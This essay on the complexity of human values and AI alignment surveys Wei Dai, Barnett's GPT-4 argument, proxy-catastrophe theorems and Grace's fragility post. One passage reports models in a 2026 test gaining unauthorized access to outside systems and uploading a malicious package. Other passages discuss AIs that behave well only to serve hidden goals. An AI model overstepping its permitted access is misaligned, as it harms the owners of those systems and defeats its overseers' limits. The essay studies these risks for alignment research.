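In a November 2025 comment, Dai considered what goodness would be if there were a single kind that different minds converged on. His top candidate was something like maximizing pleasurable experience, but he also gave a lot of credence to something nobody has thought of yet. He was unsure how to compare the pleasure of different experiences, whether they have to be real in some sense, and whether a universe full of copies of the single best experience would be ideal or would lack variety. He also listed consciousness, personal identity and population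 ethics as unsolved. Much of this list overlaps with the commenter's 2011 list, so fourteen years into the decades Dai had hoped to use, he still had no goal he could write down.

### What a developer can reliably know

Under Arbital's truth condition, the complexity thesis holds as long as developers can't reliably identify a short goal that achieves enough of the possible value. Yudkowsky suggests that a simple hand-coded goal may be unable to achieve even 20% of that value.

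On this definition, the thesis could be true today and become false later without any change in human values, for example if philosophers found a short goal in 2040 and could show that it was right. This version therefore reveals less about people than the claim Dai questioned, but it is more useful to someone about to build an AI. It also fits Dai's expectation that finding a simple goal might take decades.

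A commenter on the Arbital entry thought that complexity mattered less than whether what we want is so simple, and we are so confident about it, that we are ready to commit irrevocably to a specification soon. The commenter found it more or less obvious that we are not. Even if every human were certain of wanting nothing but as much diamond as possible, we would not be ready, because we would still have to decide, for instance, whether to risk a large certain amount of diamond for a tiny chance of vastly more. The commenter wasn't convinced that the reason we are not ready makes any difference to policy.

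A reply argued that it does, because the difficulty may affect small tasks too. If we were unsure only about humanity's long-term future, and had a simple, robust way to tell good outcomes from catastrophes, we could build an AI that carries out limited instructions and put off the larger question. But developers may not even know how to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without it filling galaxies with pink cars. Putting off the larger question isn't enough to solve this, which is the same as the cheeseburger problem.

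None of these views supports giving a powerful AI a simple final goal now, but they differ on whether that could change. Someone who is confident that our reflective values are complex can adopt a permanent rule of thumb against hard-coding a final goal. Someone who thinks those values may be simple can keep the rule only until people know what the simple goal is. A utilitarian who accepts the objection about missing details can likewise keep it only until the questions it raises are answered. Dai's 2010 argument allows a short goal even if values are complex, but only after someone has established which values scale and how they combine.

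### Dai's preference for metaphilosophy

Dai said in 2011 that he preferred a "meta-philosophical" approach over both hard-coding and CEV, though it would need an argument other than the complexity of value. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. Dai's *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013) describes three options for a developer who faces unsolved philosophical problems. The developer could solve them all first and code in the answers. The AI could use the minds of human philosophers as a black box, without anyone understanding how they make progress. Or people could learn enough about philosophical reasoning to write it as an algorithm. CEV is closest to the black box, because it relies on what people would conclude without specifying what makes their reasoning good.

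Dai gave an argument for this approach in comments in November 2025. If there are objective moral truths, aligning an AI with human values is pointless and developers should build one that can discover and follow those truths, but such an AI would be disastrous if there are none. Similarly, a developer who assumes that people can't be wrong about their values will see no need for an AI that helps people avoid moral errors. Developers have to take a position on such questions before they hard-code a goal or choose CEV. An AI that could reason well about these questions might correct a mistaken assumption, as long as its designers had not built that assumption into its goal.

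In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai described moving from science to probability theory, then to decision theory and finally to metaphilosophy, where he was making little progress alone and found almost nobody else working on it. One sceptic replied that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and that long chains of abstract reasoning go wrong without regular contact with reality. Dai called the first claim "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it. If the sceptic is right about that, there is no algorithm to find, and people would have to choose which ways of reasoning they want an AI to use.

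In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) agrees that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. But he rejects the idea that developers need an AI they would trust as dictator of the universe. If people can limit an AI's power, they have a chance to notice and correct its philosophical mistakes. Dai worries that events may move too fast for this. An otherwise well-behaved AI might have to decide quickly which alliances to join or how to modify itself, with a user who is weak at philosophy too.

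By late 2025 Dai thought a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, would probably be needed to address at least some of the risks that would remain even if AIs never seized power. He wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy. In early 2026 he worried about AIs that surpass humans in most areas but lag behind in philosophy, since by then it might be too late to stop. He later saw one narrow way out, in which the AIs realize they are bad at philosophy and understand the implications, but he expected them to lack that strategic competence by default.

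Better philosophy may not be enough if people have other reasons for the values they profess. Dai made his remark about morality as a status game in reply to a proposal for organizing public deliberation so that better arguments win. He objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that they may keep ignoring the role of status despite technical or philosophical advances. He again discussed how status games distort moral decisions in an interview for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026). If he is right, an AI that learns values from what people say will also learn positions they took to impress one another. CEV would remove those positions only if people gave them up after learning more and thinking longer, and some people might still want to impress others.

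## What language models and formal results have added, 2023 to 2026

Language models have made it possible to test how easily a machine picks up human values from data, which nobody could do in 2011. They learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it about what people want, admire and condemn, and their developers then train them further to be helpful. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that people are unaware of most of the values they rely on and so could never write them into a program, but that language models absorb these values from text.

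### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. That autumn, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 showed that one part of the problem was easier than MIRI had expected.

An AI *understands* human values if it can predict what people would approve of. Developers have a *usable function* for human values if they can get a judgment of how good any outcome is. An AI *cares* about human values if it acts to further them. Understanding alone doesn't give developers a function, because an AI that understands may lie or say nothing when asked, and having a function doesn't make any AI care about the function's output.

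Barnett claimed that GPT-4 could say, in readable text, which outcomes are good about as well as an average person could, and that it usually did what users meant even when they had said something slightly different. MIRI had treated the lack of a function that could judge outcomes this way as a serious obstacle, and had cited the complexity of value as a main reason no one had one. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares presented the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future models to fail at tasks like this. He concluded that the complexity of value is a reason for developers to have an AI learn values instead of writing them out, but is little evidence of how hard alignment is.

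Yudkowsky replied in the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that the hard part is shaping what an AI prefers, and he later repeated this in his note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Complexity makes this harder because developers have to get something large and detailed into the AI's preferences. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be useful parts, but they don't address the reason nobody can build the machine.

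Another defender of this view explained why preferences might be harder to instil than knowledge. Training on predictions corrects an AI's false beliefs about economics because they lead to bad predictions, but an AI that cares less about human welfare can be just as good at economics. A critic answered that developers choose what training penalizes, and can penalize bad behaviour as directly as bad predictions. If an AI has learned never to lie, further examples can teach it the exceptions. The defender replied that an AI might want only to calculate digits of pi, and behave well because it believes this will help it calculate them. Training on behaviour would reward it just as much as an AI that cared about human welfare. Such training therefore can't guarantee that an AI cares, but this doesn't show which of the two AIs it usually produces.

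Barnett answered that he had never said MIRI thought understanding human values was the hard part, or that GPT-4 cares about them. He thought MIRI had expected trouble both in specifying a function as good as an ordinary person's judgment and in getting an AI to maximize it, and that only the first had turned out easier. A year later he restated the point, writing that many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected an AI to follow a slightly flawed goal to its literal extreme, but that language models usually don't treat instructions that way.

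### How current models judge and act

Later measurements mostly support Barnett's claim about the function. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, with about 700 people at detecting moral values in more than 100,000 texts from social networks, news and forums. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of the human annotators and missed far fewer of the values present than the annotators did. However, the models only had to notice that a text appeals to a value such as fairness, which is easier than deciding what is fair.

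For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues collected 1,618 real dilemmas and the range of judgments people made about each. They found that models reproduced human judgments only where people largely agreed. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2025 experiment by Kilov and colleagues. On standard moral vignettes, GPT-4o beat non-expert humans on four of five measures of moral competence, but several models did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that buried the morally relevant details among irrelevant ones. Newer models may do better, but the experiment gives a reason to distrust scores on ready-made dilemmas, because someone has already picked out what matters in them, and nobody will have done this for an AI that has to rate possible futures.

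Different models also give different answers. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* covers a benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a deontological principle, a moral rule that holds whatever the consequences. Grok 4.2 carried out ethically charged requests that other models refused. So a developer who uses a model as the function for human values also adopts some of the model maker's choices.

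A 2026 case shows how models can act in ways their developer did not intend. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that some of the company's models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide the behaviour.

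These incidents are an imperfect test of caring, since a model that believed what Anthropic had told it would have expected no real victims. But someone who cared a good deal about strangers' computers would have stopped to check once the evidence suggested that the victims were real. Heylighen holds that language models have no goals of their own and therefore no motive to harm people. The incidents are compatible with this view, because the models were carrying out tasks they had been given, but they still broke into real systems.

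### Complex in one language, simple in another

In a comment that Barnett quotes in part, Soares granted that value might be complex when written in an ordinary programming language but simple relative to the concepts an AI has formed from everything it has seen. If so, value would still be complex in the usual sense, but its complexity might not hinder alignment much.

For example, specifying a telephone number of ten random digits takes about 33 bits, because there are 10¹⁰ such numbers. Someone who has a directory of 1,000 numbers that includes it needs only its position in the list, which takes about 10 bits. The directory supplies most of the information, but the number itself is no simpler.

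The choice of programming language usually makes little difference to Kolmogorov complexity, but here it can make a large one. If a language had everything a large model has learned built into it, a translator from that language to an ordinary one would have to be roughly as long as the model, and might well be longer than a full description of human values.

This makes a very short specification possible: call a language model and ask it what is good. A critic of Barnett's argument objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is equally short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Someone replied that a stranger lacks context and thinks too slowly to help a superintelligence, whereas a model built into the AI would know what the AI knows. That makes the model more useful than the stranger, but an AI following the instruction would also adopt the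 model's mistakes about what is good.

A different commenter raised another difficulty. The more an AI knows about the world, the less information it takes to specify any goal, including a bad one. In the directory, every number takes about 10 bits, so having the directory doesn't make anyone more likely to ring the right person. If training favours simple goals, it will favour the right goal only if that goal is simpler for the AI than its rivals, and greater knowledge may shorten the descriptions of all of them.

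Soares himself did not expect value to be simple relative to the concepts of real AIs. He saw little evidence that language models' concepts were compact or correct, and pointed out that monkeys have no concept of inclusive genetic fitness although evolution selected them for it. Someone objected that a model which understands human writing so well must grasp the concepts the words express. But a model could use the word "good" as people do in every case they have written about and still differ from them in cases nobody has considered, which a powerful optimizer might seek out.

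The size of the human genome roughly limits how complex innate values can be. The genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or less than 800 megabytes. One commenter estimated that GPT-4 was about 1,000 times larger. If evolution put our basic desires into our genes, as in the godshatter argument, describing them shouldn't take more data than the genome holds, apart from the biology that turns genes into brains. The limit doesn't cover what people learn to value from their culture, such as a religion or chess. It also does little to settle Dai's question, since a one-line rule and a description as long as several hundred books would both fit.

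### Reported and extrapolated values

Another commenter thought that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people report when asked what they value or what they would do in various situations. MIRI meant something like the extrapolated values that CEV would produce. GPT-4 or a random person could supply the first kind. Reaching the second would take new moral ideas and arguments, which the commenter considered about as hard as new science and well beyond GPT-4. Later models are much stronger, so the judgment about GPT-4 may not apply to them, but the distinction between the two meanings doesn't depend on it.

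Barnett agreed that a complete solution would need extrapolated values, but he argued that reported values help a lot with an AI that carries out limited tasks, which is the kind Yudkowsky had recommended building first. The old cheeseburger example supports him, because a model trained on what people write about food, pets and neighbours doesn't need a programmer to tell it to spare the neighbour's dog.

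Soares thought that a model could answer ethical dilemmas as well as a person and still be far from knowing what is worth optimizing for. He predicted that upcoming models, if trained only on text from before 1991, would not come up with something like CEV when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He also warned against having an AI extrapolate from a model's picture of human reflection, because small flaws in that picture could compound into large differences in the conclusions reached.

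Dai's question was about the values people would endorse after reflection, but almost all the evidence from language models is about the values people report. A model that matches people's present judgments has learned their apparent values, which Dai already granted were complex. No test can compare a model with people's reflective values, because nobody has a record of them. A model that learned Bob's sentencing habits perfectly would also learn how his hunger and the local sports results affect his sentences, and Bob would want to discard both influences.

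### What the 2026 theorems prove

If a good approximation to human values is now fairly easy to get, how good it has to be matters a great deal. Cross and colleagues studied this mathematically. In their model, developers train an AI until its value function passes some test of similarity to the human one, then let it optimize the world. Any function that passes the test is a proxy. As the AI becomes more powerful, the world becomes more likely to end up in the states that the proxy rates highest. A proxy is *catastrophic* if this drives human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method of optimization.

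The simplest version has a finite number of states, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the test limits the share of states on which the two functions may disagree. If humans rate no state as a perfect 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass as soon as the test allows one disagreement. The proxy copies the human function everywhere except at the worst state, which it rates 1. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction:

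| What the trains do | Human value | Proxy's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states. One optimizer in the paper multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × the proxy's value), where k is the AI's power, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four states start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 70% at k = 10 and over 99.99% at k = 100. The average human value falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then almost to zero. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so a test that ruled out every proxy that is wrong about only one setting could not allow even one error in a million.

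The more states humans rate as perfect, the more errors a proxy must make to be catastrophic. If humans rate some states as perfect and use at least three different ratings overall, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. With 30 perfect states out of 100, it must be wrong about at least 31.

In the continuous version, the world has a fixed number of smoothly varying quantities, and the proxy must stay within a small tolerance of the human function in all but a small share of cases. Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic proxy exists however strict these limits are. They build one by adding a very thin spike to the human function at its worst point, with some smaller adjustments, so that the worst state has the highest proxy value.

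This result holds for every value function in the model, including very simple ones. Suppose the world consists of one quantity between 0 and 1, and people want as much of it as possible. A proxy can match this preference almost perfectly except in a sliver next to 0, where it rises sharply to its maximum. If the sliver is a billionth of the range, a test on a million random points has about a 0.1% chance of hitting it.

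So if our reflective values turned out to be simple, they would be easier to specify exactly, and an exact specification would leave no proxy to worry about. But their simplicity would not make a near miss safe, even if an AI learned them from data with only a tiny error.

Simplicity might still make the bad proxies less *likely*. A function with a spike takes longer to describe, because the description must include the spike's location and width, and there is some evidence that machine learning favours simpler functions. Cross and colleagues mention this tendency but don't think it settles how likely the bad proxies are. How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody knows which language best represents a given training process.

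Their third version concerns an AI that has learned every attribute people care about and aims for more of each, but trades them off at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant's AI aims to increase both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but may spend the whole budget on cheap ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely. Such an AI always improves one attribute when it can do so without reducing another. But for each possible outcome that leaves no such improvement to make, including the one people like least, some proxy of this kind will drive the world towards it.

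How much people lose when an AI weights their values differently depends on which combinations are possible. Suppose people value two attributes as 2a + b, while the AI values them as a + 2b. If the two must add up to 1, the AI chooses only b, and people get 1 when they could have had 2. If the limit is instead a² + b² = 1, which favors a mix of the two, people get about 1.79 out of a possible 2.24. Even a complete version of Frankena's list of values would therefore not be a full specification. Heylighen makes a similar point about shopping, where even someone who could list 24 criteria would still have to decide how much each one counts and whether they simply add up.

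Cross and colleagues proved that these proxies exist but did not show that training is likely to produce them. They call the spiked proxy unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The catastrophe also occurs only in the limit of unlimited optimizing power, so they suggest designs that optimize less hard. A quantilizer, for example, chooses at random from the best few per cent of its options. Suppose a proxy for the 20-switch railway is wrong about only one setting, which causes a crash but gets the top rating. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of settings would choose that setting about once in 10,000 tries, while an AI that always takes the top-rated setting would choose it every time.

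### How close is close enough

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, had questioned whether getting human values slightly wrong is so dangerous in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019). Yudkowsky's examples leave out an entire value, such as consciousness, which she compared to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. Machine learning systems trained on examples generate imperfect faces, but they still look like faces. She expected learned values to have similarly mild flaws, and so to lose much less than hand-written ones.

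The comparison with faces works less well for an AI that maximizes. A generated face is a typical example of what the system has learned. When researchers adjust an image to make a network respond as strongly as possible, they often get noise and strange patterns. The spiked proxies have the same weakness, since they are accurate about nearly every state but wrong about the one that scores highest.

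A commenter on Grace's post asked what "close" should mean. If it means being right about nearly all states, it guarantees very little about the state a proxy rates highest. But if the proxy is never off by more than 0.05, the state it rates highest can be at most 0.1 worse than the best one, because the proxy could overrate that state by 0.05 and underrate the best one by 0.05. Value isn't fragile under this stricter standard, but developers can't confirm by sampling that a proxy meets it, because a single unexamined state could have a larger error.

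Grace also doubted that an AI's first set of values would be final. If AI gradually becomes a larger part of the world and people can keep modifying it, the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. Laws and social pressure already counter some of the ways that corporations and political competition move the world away from what most people want. She thought that by the time AI controlled most decisions, its values might be good enough for a future we would recognize as a utopia, though not the best possible one. Anthropic was able to investigate the 2026 incidents and to have METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigate them too. Cross and colleagues fear that a far more powerful AI could run out of control without warning, leaving no time for such investigations.

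Correction also requires people to recognize a mistake. Another commenter on Grace's post, who had once written a partial counter-argument to the complexity and fragility claims, worried more about "ignorance of values". People don't know what their real values are, especially in situations they have never faced, so designers can't specify those values and an AI can't simply learn them. People would notice an AI flooding a room or breaking into a company's computers, but they might see no reason to correct one that carefully preserved something they would have stopped valuing after enough thought.
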